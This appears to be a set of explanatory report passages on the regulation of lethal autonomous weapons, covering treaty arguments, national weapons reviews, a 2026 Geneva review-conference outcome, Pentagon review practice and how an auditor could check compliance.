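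Opponents of a treaty argue that existing law is generally sufficient because it bans indiscriminate attacks, requires precautions and applies to any technology. They also argue that a treaty might set definitions that engineers soon make obsolete, or ban a weapon that would harm fewer civilians than the alternatives. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States has opposed negotiating new law and argued for voluntary commitments, although its 2021 proposal for a code of conduct won little support.

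States review their own weapons, usually in secret and by their own standards. One state might accept a weapon that identifies targets correctly 90 per cent of the time, while another insists on 99. This is a weakness in the existing law, but a treaty that banned unpredictable weapons without stating how much evidence is needed to show that a weapon is predictable would have the same weakness. Agreement on what a review must test, and in which conditions, might do more to prevent accidents than such a ban.

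The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews reports that on 21 November 2026, at the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, the member states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not ordered negotiations on a binding instrument. In October, 163 states had urged such negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee.

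### From requirement to practice

There is little public evidence of how the Pentagon applies this directive. According to Human Rights Watch, a spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review, just over six years after it was introduced. Asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. The lack of reviews up to 2019 may simply mean that every weapon was exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and a waiver may never become public.

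The Navy put two mine-hunting systems into use before completing the usual tests, although it had rules on testing at the time, which gives some reason to doubt that forces follow such rules. To check whether a force follows its rules on autonomous weapons, an auditor would need the conditions written into each approval, the trial results for those conditions, and logs of where units used the weapon. If a log showed that a unit had used a weapon in a snow-covered forest when the weapon's approval and trials covered only desert, the force would have broken its own rule.
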